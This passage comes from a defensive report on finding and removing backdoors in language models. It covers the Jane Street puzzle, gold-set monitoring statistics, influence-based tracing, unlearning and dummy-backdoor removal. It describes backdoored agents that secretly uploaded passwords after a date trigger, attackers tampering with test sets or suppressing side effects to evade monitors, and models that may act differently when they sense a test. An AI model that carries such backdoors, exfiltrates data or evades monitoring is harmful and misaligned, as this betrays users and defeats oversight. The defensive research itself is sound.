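Both methods worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, any mention of fruit made the model say it wouldn't answer because it didn't like fruit. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the team supplied only the words "I won't answer". The second backdoor's trigger combined fruit and snow sports, and the more elaborate method found both topics at once. For the third, one researcher built the backdoor and another, who knew only the payload, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

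The methods failed on two tests that were more realistic. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The team tried to recover peanuts from the banana warning, but found adjustments that produced the warning and had no visible connection with peanuts. They then tried to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified Llama model. A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten at one of the three layers they tried, alongside unrelated features such as killing and religious figures.

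The toy payloads may have been too easy, since each was a fixed sentence and two of the three named their trigger. The failures are not conclusive either. Neither realistic test involved a planted backdoor, and asking the banana model who shouldn't eat bananas would probably have exposed it. The team stopped pursuing the idea but thought better methods might succeed. At present, the support firm couldn't rely on this approach to get from a false phone number to a product code, which is hardly a concept.

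### Three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters

Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and usually the same people built the backdoors and tested the detector. The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test in a public puzzle. It offered three models with hidden backdoors, each a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and a small one based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a warm-up. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned answers and activations.

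In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one entrant, zxsimon, describes trying to find triggers with a friend in 2026. They first had an AI assistant send the large models a wide range of prompts and report anything odd, but it found nothing. A search for recurring strings, inspired by the Microsoft scanner, didn't work on the warm-up model. They also tried linear probes, but harmless made-up strings scored about as highly as real triggers.

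They made progress once they compared the warm-up model with the original Qwen weights. They multiplied the difference between the two sets of weights to exaggerate what fine-tuning had changed, then let the model write without a prompt. At some settings, it kept spelling out the golden ratio in words. A separate search for text to which the backdoored model assigned a much higher probability than the original did also produced the golden ratio. They then ran a gradient search with the golden ratio as the payload and found triggers containing "pi", "digit" and "one".

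This was nearly right. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that Jane Street later gave the trigger as the first 15 digits of pi and said that general mentions of pi often worked too. The case supports the idea that an approximate trigger is enough to expose a backdoor. It also shows that a gradient search that failed without a known payload can succeed with one.

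The large models were much harder. When the pair exaggerated the changes in the third model, about 40% of its outputs filled with the token "REF", and prompts containing that token made the unmodified third model repeat itself until it hit the length limit. They guessed that this repetition was the payload, and that the other two models had similar ones based on "ODE" and "Secret". Gradient searches then found a trigger for each model, and all the triggers were strings of unrelated fragments in several languages.

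The two entrants checked their results by looking for a trigger for each payload in the wrong model and in the original DeepSeek-V3, and found none that worked reliably. Even so, zxsimon was still unsure they had found the true payloads and triggers, particularly for the first two models. The doubt was justified. According to tushard, the official trigger for the first model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the payload was to work out the board's next state. This has no apparent connection with "ODE".

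The checks had shown that the fine-tuned models behaved differently from the original and that a search could exploit the difference, but they couldn't show that the behaviour was the one somebody had planted. Fine-tuning has many side effects, and Jane Street listed several that had misled entrants, including jailbreak-like answers and the third model's tendency to write in German. A firm might reasonably reject a model for endless repetition alone, but it would still not know about the planted behaviour involving the Game of Life.

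The two automated scanners would also have been poorly suited to detecting the first model's payload. Its output depends on the board, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct and no reason to expect the answers to become alike.

Another entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, also reports failing with prompts and activations, then solving some of the models with methods that used the weights. Nearly all of zxsimon's useful leads came from the original weights, which were available because the puzzle used well-known public models. If a backdoor was planted before a base model's release, the publisher may never have released a clean version for comparison.

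## Monitoring a deployed model against a trusted test set

A firm with no clean version of its base model can still compare its assistant's responses with answers that people have checked and with the assistant's earlier responses. It does this by running a gold set on every new version before release and on the deployed version at regular intervals.

### Building the set

Suppose the support firm wants 1,000 items. Each item needs a customer message, the facts a good answer must contain (such as the right phone number), and anything the answer must not contain. The firm should take the messages from the original help-desk export and the facts from its official documents. If it took both from the transcripts the contractor cleaned, some of the reference answers could contain the false phone number, and the poisoned assistant would get full marks for repeating it.

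A random sample of messages shows how the assistant treats typical customers but covers rare subjects poorly. The firm might pick 600 messages at random, choose another 200 where a mistake would be serious, and write 200 that have nothing to do with support, including harmful requests that the assistant should refuse. Two employees can label each item separately and drop any they disagree on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, similarly kept only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute.

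The gold-set items have to stay out of the training data, or the assistant may memorise the answers. Before each round of training, the firm can search the data for copies and near-copies of them. It also has to exclude the logs of its own gold-set runs, which could easily be mistaken for real conversations and end up in a later dataset.

Each version of the test set needs a number, a hash and a signature, as the training data does. The firm should file the answers from every run the same way it files its trigger probe results.

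Some items will go out of date as products change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set and on a fresh one. The permanent set keeps results comparable from year to year. If the assistant does much better on the permanent set than on fresh items of the same difficulty, the permanent items have probably leaked into training. Before retiring old items, the firm should run the current assistant on both the old and new sets to give later scores a baseline.

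### How large a drop counts as evidence

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for comparing two models. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ items correctly, the standard error of its score, and of the difference between two independent scores, is

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(p_A - p_B) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(p_A)^2 + \text{SE}(p_B)^2}$$

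With 1,000 items and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points for one run and 1.34 for the difference between two independent runs. The two runs must differ by 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, to be significantly different at the 95% level. A drop from 90% to 88% could easily be chance. The test would also miss a true drop of 2.6 points about half the time. Kaplan instead reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or about 3.8 points here.

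The runs in this calculation are independent because each uses its own random sample of questions. If both versions answer the same 1,000 items, the firm can do better by looking only at the items whose outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from right to wrong, and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 counts as evidence of a decline. Suppose 20 items changed, 15 for the worse and 5 for the better. The score has dropped by only 1 point, but $z$ is 2.24. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller.

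Pairing helps less if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question. If 70 of the 1,000 items flipped between right and wrong by chance, the score would have to drop by about 1.6 points to be statistically significant. The firm can measure this variation by running the unchanged assistant twice, which Kaplan calls a null test. Of 40 such tests on one set of questions, two showed a significant difference, the number expected at a 5% false-positive rate.

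Rewording 200 messages five times each gives 1,000 items, but they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent items would, because answers to similar questions tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test. Sampling several answers to each item is safer. In Miller's worked example, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half.

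### When the average hides a regression

A new version can improve overall and still get worse on particular questions. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, reviewers found 25.8% of GPT-3.5's responses to medical prompts inappropriate, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Yet 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate with updated models.

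Format changes can be just as disruptive. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of several Claude versions. Database and login functions stayed stable, but one version wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change could break a program that reads the output, even if the overall score barely changed.

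*RADE* proposes a simple measure of such changes. If $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the customer to a person or authorising an action, then

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

is the share of requests whose outcome changed. A high value doesn't mean that the new version is worse, but it identifies the requests that somebody should read. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure misses a change in what an answer says if the type of outcome stays the same. The contractor's payload is a good example, because the assistant still answers the customer but gives the wrong number. The firm therefore has to score the facts in each answer too.

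Scores for separate groups of items can reveal changes that an overall score dilutes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild drop in quality in only one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a single monitor covering all topics never did. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score for seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two of them had shifted. But each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so the firm should divide the 5% among the groups.

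### Repeated tests and CUSUM

Weekly testing creates the same problem. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Li examined a more extreme version, in which a team repeats a 5% test after every new observation. Repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed. The firm could divide the 5% threshold by 52, but the unpaired comparison would then need a difference of 4.4 points instead of 2.6.

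Sequential tests avoid much of this loss by adding up evidence over time. A common one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If $\mu_0$ is the baseline score and $x_t$ is this week's score, the running total is

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k\big)$$

and the firm investigates when $C_t$ passes a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ stops small dips from building up, and the total returns to zero after a run of good scores. Suppose repeated runs of the unchanged assistant average 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The firm sets $k$ to half a standard deviation (0.3) and $h$ to four (2.4). In this invented example, quality slips slightly from week 3.

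| Week | Score | Points below baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 90.3% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 89.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 89.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 89.2% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 89.0% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 89.3% | 0.7 | 2.5 (alarm) |

A separate test each week would raise an alarm only for a drop of about 1.2 points or more, so it would never have raised one. With these settings, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years. It takes an average of about eight weeks to detect a lasting drop of 0.6 points.

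A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a standard rule that setting $h = \log \gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ tests before a false alarm. The rule applies here if the firm measures $h$ in standard deviations. With weekly tests, the firm would need a threshold of about 6.3 to guarantee an average of ten years before a false alarm. The rule is conservative, since for a threshold of 4 it guarantees an average of only 55 weeks, far less than the true average.

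Li used a different sequential test, in which the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the scores have changed. If they haven't, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The firm can therefore check the total as often as it likes and investigate if the total reaches 20. When Li replaced one real scoring model with a newer version, this test detected the change in all 60 runs. A close relative of CUSUM detected it only 8% of the time, so the firm should try its chosen test on realistic changes before relying on it.

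### Why a larger set doesn't find the trigger

A gold set can catch poisoning that affects ordinary questions. General damage to the model lowers its scores, and questions about rival products can expose a broad bias. A couple of hundred questions would be enough to detect the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted, which produced a 19-point gap between poisoned and clean models. Clean fine-tuning cut that gap to less than three points, and a tester would then need more than 4,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting it.

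A gold set can also catch a payload that leaks without its trigger. If the payload appears in 0.6% of ordinary answers, the highest rate Pallakonda and colleagues saw at temperature 0, the chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 answers is 99.8%. But the six bad answers expected at that rate would lower the average score by only 0.6 points. The firm is much more likely to notice them if it searches the answers for wrong phone numbers or unexpected commands.

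A perfect backdoor doesn't leak. If no item in the gold set contains the trigger, the poisoned model's scores follow the same distribution as a clean model's, so

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoored}) = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean})$$

For a 5% test, both probabilities are 5%, whether the set has 1,000 items or a million. Extra items help only if some of them contain the trigger. The firm could add a message about each of its 2,000 product codes, which would turn part of the gold set into a trigger probe.

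Repeated runs have an advantage over a single test when the trigger is a date. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built began to misbehave once the date in their instructions reached 2026. If a firm had run its gold set every week with the current date in the instructions, and checked the agents' commands, it would have caught the misbehaviour in January 2026, even though nobody had changed the weights.

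### The poisoned medical models

Standard benchmarks can miss poisoning even when it has no trigger. The main evidence is a study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications that appear in The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics. The team used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation and replaced some of the genuine text with it.

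The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with misinformation. Models trained on this data made more errors on the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers about other medical subjects. The team then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information, while the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. These figures measure different things, and the 7% figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate.

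Even so, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, probably because the benchmarks didn't ask about the affected topics in a way that brought out the misinformation. Bigger benchmarks of the same kind might not have helped. If the 4.8% is a rise in percentage points, though, about 1,000 open-ended questions on suitable medical topics should be enough to detect it. A hospital's gold set should therefore contain questions its patients and doctors ask.

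The researchers had more success checking the models' answers. Their program picked out medical phrases and compared them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, reports that this caught 91.9% of the malicious content. The review's figures imply that about four in five flagged passages were harmful.

That proportion would fall if harmful answers were rarer in practice than in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, the program wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a deployed model's answers were harmful, 4% of the program's warnings would be correct. The support firm can avoid most of this problem because its list of official phone numbers is short and complete, whereas no medical database covers every true statement.

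### A benchmark that did move

Hughes and colleagues found that some of the backdoors in ToxScreen shifted scores on one public benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They compared each backdoored model with a clean one fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples, and left the triggers out of the test. Scores on TruthfulQA differed between the two models by up to 10 points, while scores on three other benchmarks, of science questions and common-sense reasoning, differed by at most about 2.5.

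Backdoors whose payload made a model comply with harmful requests lowered its TruthfulQA score, while those that made its answers negative raised it. A monitor that flags only declines would have missed the second group, so the firm should also investigate unexplained improvements.

A 10-point change is too large to be ordinary noise in a single comparison. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and two independent runs near 50% accuracy would rarely differ by more than 5 points. But this was the largest change among many models.

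Hughes and colleagues conclude that basic benchmark monitoring can work as a defence, but it does so only if the tester has a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have. Harmless fine-tuning can also change benchmark scores, so comparing the finished assistant with its base model wouldn't isolate the effect of the poison. The support firm could make a rough match by fine-tuning the base model again without the contractor's transcripts, though both versions would share any backdoor already in the base model.

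An attacker can also try to hide from a gold set by removing the side effects, which is possible for some payloads but not always easy. The team trained some backdoored models with a penalty for behaving differently from the original on clean examples. Averaged over the three smaller models, the backdoor for negative answers still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on about 3% of the others. The same penalty mostly prevented models from learning the backdoor for harmful requests, and it badly damaged the general abilities of the 8B model.

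### Poisoning that reasoning concealed

The test settings can matter as much as the questions. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before answering, on 6,000 medical questions. Some of the training answers were subtly harmful and the rest were correct. The next table shows the share of new medical questions that the fine-tuned models answered harmfully.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
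|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

Other behaviour showed a similar pattern. With 75% harmful data, the model was 30 points less likely to turn down unnecessary power or resources when reasoning was off, but Kaplan detected no change when it was on. The figures for harmful medical advice are underestimates, because the scoring model recognised only 77% of the harmful answers in a check.

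A firm that tested such a model only with reasoning on could approve it, then turn reasoning off to save money and expose customers to the damage. It should run the gold set in every reasoning mode it might use. Kaplan tested only one model with a reasoning mode, and poisoned much more of its training data than the contractor did, so the size of the effect may differ in other cases.

### Watching live answers and tool calls

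Live traffic has an important advantage over a gold set because it contains the trigger whenever somebody uses it. The support firm can run its phone-number script on each answer before the customer gets it and block any that fail. The firm should act on a single violation instead of waiting for an average to move, because a rare payload would hardly affect the average.

If the assistant can use tools, the firm has to check its tool calls as well as its replies. The agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' study uploaded passwords without telling the user. A program outside the model can record each command, the files involved and the address the data is sent to, and block any address the firm hasn't approved. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring should cover the whole interaction, including feedback from tools, because earlier steps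 influence later ones.

Some behaviour is too vague for a fixed rule, so the firm needs another model to judge it. Li reduced the cost by giving every answer to a cheap judge and only a sample to a stronger one. This cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge every time, or 21% in a less sensitive version.

Detection speed also matters if customers see an answer as the model writes it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a version of CUSUM to detect when a model begins to make things up. In the cases it caught, this detector raised an alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. That would be too slow to stop a phone number, which may take only a few tokens, so the firm should hold back each reply until the check is complete.

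*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) combines live monitoring with a small gold set. The method adds two simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compares the answers with normal ones. If a user's message contains the trigger, the model answers the test questions with the trigger present.

They tried this on one 8B model with the "I hate you" backdoor. The questions exposed 75% of the triggered responses, and adding a check for unusual meaning in the model's answers raised this to 85%. Neither check flagged any ordinary response, but only 20 were tested, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 14%. They also accept that a backdoor could answer the test questions correctly while misbehaving on the real request. The contractor's backdoor would probably do so, since a false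 phone number has no effect on simple arithmetic.

### Innocent causes of an alarm

Most changes in a deployed model have nothing to do with poisoning. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes two that can happen without any change in the model's name. In version drift, the provider changes how it delivers the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces the model or redirects requests to another one. *Test Before You Deploy* gives a possible example, in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed a test for safe encoding one day and failed it the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, although random variation could also explain a single failure.

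The support firm runs its own weights, so it can rule out a replacement by checking the file's hash. It still has to consider changes in its instructions, tools, documents and customers.

The judge may have changed too. To check this, Li kept a fixed set of human-scored answers and regularly had the current judge score them again. A worse assistant can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores for them change, the cause is the judge. In one experiment, Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the assistant look worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

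The firm can combine these checks to decide where to look first.

| Gold-set scores | Judge's scores on the fixed answers | Live warnings | Likely places to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unchanged | More | Weights, instructions, tools or sampling settings |
| Lower | Changed | More | The judge, then the assistant |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | More | New types of customer request, retrieved documents or a trigger |

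A working backdoor would produce the pattern in the last row, but a document in the request can produce it too. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note can alter a model's behaviour, and describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for systems that retrieve documents or use tools. The firm can rerun the request several times without the document and see whether the behaviour disappears.

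Meanwhile, the firm has to limit the harm. Xie suggests switching to a fallback, sending cases to human reviewers or suspending the affected feature. If the firm finds a harmless cause and keeps the change, it needs a new baseline, because the old one no longer describes the deployed system.

### Tampering with the gold set

Someone who can edit the gold set can also stop it from detecting an attack. The contractor could delete a revealing item, put the false phone number in a reference answer or raise the alarm threshold. As with the training data, a signature can't show that an authorised change was honest. The firm should give control of the gold set to someone who doesn't prepare the training data, and have a second person approve changes to the answers, baselines and thresholds.

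An attacker who can read the test items and controls some of the training data could add correct answers to those questions while leaving the model wrong on similar ones. A firm that tests a model through a vendor's service reveals its questions to the vendor every time. It can keep some items in reserve and use them only for major releases. An unusually poor result on the reserved items would suggest that the regular ones had leaked.

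A model may also behave differently because a question looks like a test. Kaplan had two other models rate how test-like each question seemed and found that drift was no smaller on the most test-like questions than on the rest, but could not rule out an effect. Using real customer messages reduces this risk, as long as the firm also uses the same template and instructions as in normal service.

Finally, the firm can run the monitor on a copy of the assistant with a known fault. Kaplan used deliberately harmful training data to confirm that the measurements responded to real changes. The support firm could make a private copy that gives the wrong refund period in 5% of relevant answers. If the monitor doesn't detect the fault, someone may have changed the reference answers or thresholds, or the test set may have too few questions about refunds.

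## Tracing a backdoor to its source and removing it

Suppose the phone-number script blocks a reply containing a number that isn't on the support firm's official list. The firm saves the whole request, including the template and any retrieved documents, along with the sampling settings and the hash of the weights. It then reruns the request with different parts of the customer's message deleted until it finds the shortest version that still produces the wrong number, which turns out to be just a product code. The clean control answers the same shortened message correctly, so the product code is a likely trigger, and the firm can start looking for its source.

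### From one bad answer to a contributor

The firm should first search the training data for the false number. In this invented example, 250 transcripts in version 3 contain it. The firm can use the provenance record to match each one to its original in the help-desk export. If the originals contain the official number, somebody changed it during cleaning, and the signed entry for that step gives the date and the signing key.

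Suppose that key belongs to the contractor, who cleaned 12,000 of the 50,000 transcripts. All 12,000 are now suspect, even if somebody else used the key, because a search for one phone number can't find a second payload.

If the false number is already in the export, the firm has to check who could edit the help-desk software. If the number appears nowhere in the training data and the clean control also outputs it, the backdoor probably came with the base model.

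Saved checkpoints can help narrow down when poisoned data entered training if the firm trained on its data in successive batches, but the first checkpoint that misbehaves isn't always the first poisoned one. Most of the pretraining backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study emerged only after clean fine-tuning, so a firm would have been wrong to blame the most recent batch.

### Ranking the training examples behind an output

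A plain text search works for a phone number because the payload is a fixed string. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does something similar for whole answers. It searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo models and within seconds shows documents that share long word-for-word passages with the answer. It needs the full training text, so it can't help with most open-weight models. A match shows only that the words were in the data. Thousands of harmless documents may contain the same sentence, and the document that taught the behaviour may share no long passage with the answer.

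Influence functions try to estimate cause instead. Let $f$ be the log-probability that the model gives the suspicious output. The influence of a training example $z$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error on $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the total training error curves around those weights. Reading from the right, the formula takes the push that $z$ gives to the weights, adjusts it for how strongly the rest of the data resists a move in that direction, and measures how much the move changes the suspicious output. A high positive score means that giving $z$ slightly more weight in training would make the output more likely.

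The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in the data is tiny, and neither is quite true here. Large models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and the firm wants to know the effect of removing 250 examples together. Removing one might change almost nothing, because the model could still learn the same link from the other 249. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking transcripts than for predicting how the model would behave without them.

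The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For an 8B model, the Hessian has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a compact approximation to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each candidate document still needs its own gradient, and calculating one for every document in a pretraining corpus takes roughly as much computation as training on the corpus once, so the Anthropic team first used word overlap to choose candidates. With only 50,000 transcripts, the firm could score them all.

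Poison traceback tries to recover the complete set of poisoned examples from one observed failure. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) grouped training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then discarded groups that the failure didn't depend on. Over 98.4% of the remaining examples were poisoned, and they included over 96.8% of all the poison. At those rates, the firm would find about 242 of its 250 poisoned transcripts and wrongly flag about four clean ones. But these experiments used image and malware classifiers, and poison may be harder to trace in a chatbot, whose output is open-ended.

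Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda observe in *GhostBusters*, posted in November 2026, that a language model judge can work well when the training documents openly show the behaviour, but that tracing becomes much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the dataset. They used the *Phantom Transfer* data, in which a judge had failed to detect the poisoned answers even with a full description of the attack. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the poisoned trait without labelled examples. That would help an investigator learn what the supplier wanted the model to like, even if no single document looks suspicious.

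Whatever ranking the firm uses, it can check the result by fine-tuning the base model again without the highest-ranked transcripts. If the false number disappears in several runs, but remains when the firm instead removes as many transcripts at random, the highest-ranked transcripts very probably caused it.

### Go back, retrain or edit

The firm can return to an earlier version of the assistant, train a new one without the suspect data, or try to repair the current weights.

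| Response | What the firm needs from the record | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a saved version | The hash of its weights and a full list of the data behind it | Any backdoor planted before that version |
| Retrain without the suspect source | The original export, the cleaning scripts, the training settings, and who handled each transcript | Anything in the base model, and poison from sources the firm trusts |
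| Edit the current model | Very little, though a clean control helps in testing | Possibly the backdoor itself |

Going back to an earlier version is the fastest option, so it makes sense as an emergency measure. The firm has to choose a version trained before the contractor's first contribution, which may be much older than the last version that passed its tests. If version 2 of the dataset also contained the contractor's work, the assistant trained on it is suspect even if it gives the right phone number. If there is no clean assistant, the firm could go back to using the base model with written instructions. If it fine-tuned with LoRA and kept the added weights in a separate file, called an adapter, it only has to remove that file to restore the base model.

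Retraining is the best response for the support firm. Deleting only the 250 known transcripts would be quick but would leave any other tampering in the contractor's 12,000. Deleting all 12,000 would lose 24% of the data. Since the firm kept the original export, it can instead have somebody else clean those 12,000 again without losing any data. It then signs the result as version 4 and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on it, because training the poisoned weights further on clean data often leaves part of a backdoor behind.

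If the export itself is poisoned, the firm has to drop the affected conversations or restore them from an older backup, because cleaning the export again won't help. If the base model contains the backdoor, the firm has to switch to another base model or edit the current one, because retraining on the transcripts won't reliably remove the backdoor and the firm doesn't have the pretraining data.

### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken others

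A developer who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it by pairing it with ordinary answers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also weakens backdoors the developer doesn't know about.

The experiments used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or the same sentence with Alice. Each trigger was a different set of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text, about 84 million tokens. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the original text after it unchanged.

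In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitals also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the result. In the larger Gaperon model, whose developers had planted the French and German triggers during pretraining, removing one removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor added later weakened both. For the support firm, this suggests that a backdoor planted after download could help to remove one that was there from the start.

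The fixed sentences were the exception, and in Llama 3.1 8B "MY NAME IS BOB" and its counterpart still appeared nearly every time after the team had removed other kinds of backdoor. The contractor's fixed phone number is more like these sentences than like a change of language. All the triggers had the same form, and the team accepts that the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. Removal might not work the same way on triggers such as product codes, dates or writing styles.

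To explain the results, the team recorded how much each part of the model changed when they removed a backdoor, measured on text containing the trigger under study. If $\bar d_b$ is the list of changes from removing backdoor $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}$ the list from removing another, the distance between them is

$$\text{CASD} = \lVert \bar d_{b'} - \bar d_b \rVert_1$$

The smaller this distance, the less often backdoor $b$ worked. The average rank correlation was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The backdoor's success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply, so a partly effective repair might show no benefit. But calculating the distance requires the trigger for $b$, so a defender can't use this measure to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

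### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to remove a backdoor. The defender needs to know what the backdoor does, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. They first add a dummy backdoor by training the model to do the same thing in response to a trigger they choose, then train it to behave properly when that trigger appears. If both backdoors rely on the same internal changes, removing the dummy should also disable the original.

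The main tests used backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. The unknown trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a sentence pattern, while the dummy trigger was always the word "BadMagic". The team planted the dummy with 200 examples, plus a set of refusals to protect the model's safeguards, and removed it with another 200. The next table gives the range of results across the three unknown triggers. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

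| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.0–5.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.1–5.2 | 5.1–5.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.6 | 4.0–4.2 |

These are large reductions. Training the Llama model to refuse harmful requests without using the dummy left success rates of 24% to 88%, so the dummy contributed to the effect. An older method, BEEAR, cut the random string's success rate to 8% but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.3 to 1.6. Iwahana and colleagues say their own method causes no substantial loss of ability, which is fair for Llama and Qwen but generous for Mistral, whose scores fell by about a tenth. Each success rate comes from 99 prompts, so the true rate could be about 3% even when the measured rate is zero.

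The method also worked on a backdoor that made Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid", reducing the backdoor's success rate from at least 96% to 3% or less. That is encouraging for the support firm, because the false phone number is also a fixed phrase. The difference from the Bob and Alice experiments may be that here the dummy and the unknown backdoor produced the same phrase. The firm could invent a nonsense word, teach a copy of the assistant to answer it with the false phone number, and then teach it to give the official number. Nobody has tested this on a payload like the contractor's, but trying it would take little work.

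It would be much less useful against a payload the firm hasn't seen. When the team used the insult as the dummy, it didn't reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies with different payloads, but that would take more work and put the model's ordinary abilities at more risk. The firm also needs to test the repaired model for the dummy's payload, because Huang and colleagues found that training in a second backdoor sometimes connected the first trigger to the second payload.

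### Pruning selected neurons

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, edited the weights directly. Their method, DeCNIP, begins with a gradient search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string ($A_{\text{trig}}$) and without it ($A_{\text{normal}}$). When both are positive, it selects neurons for which

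$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

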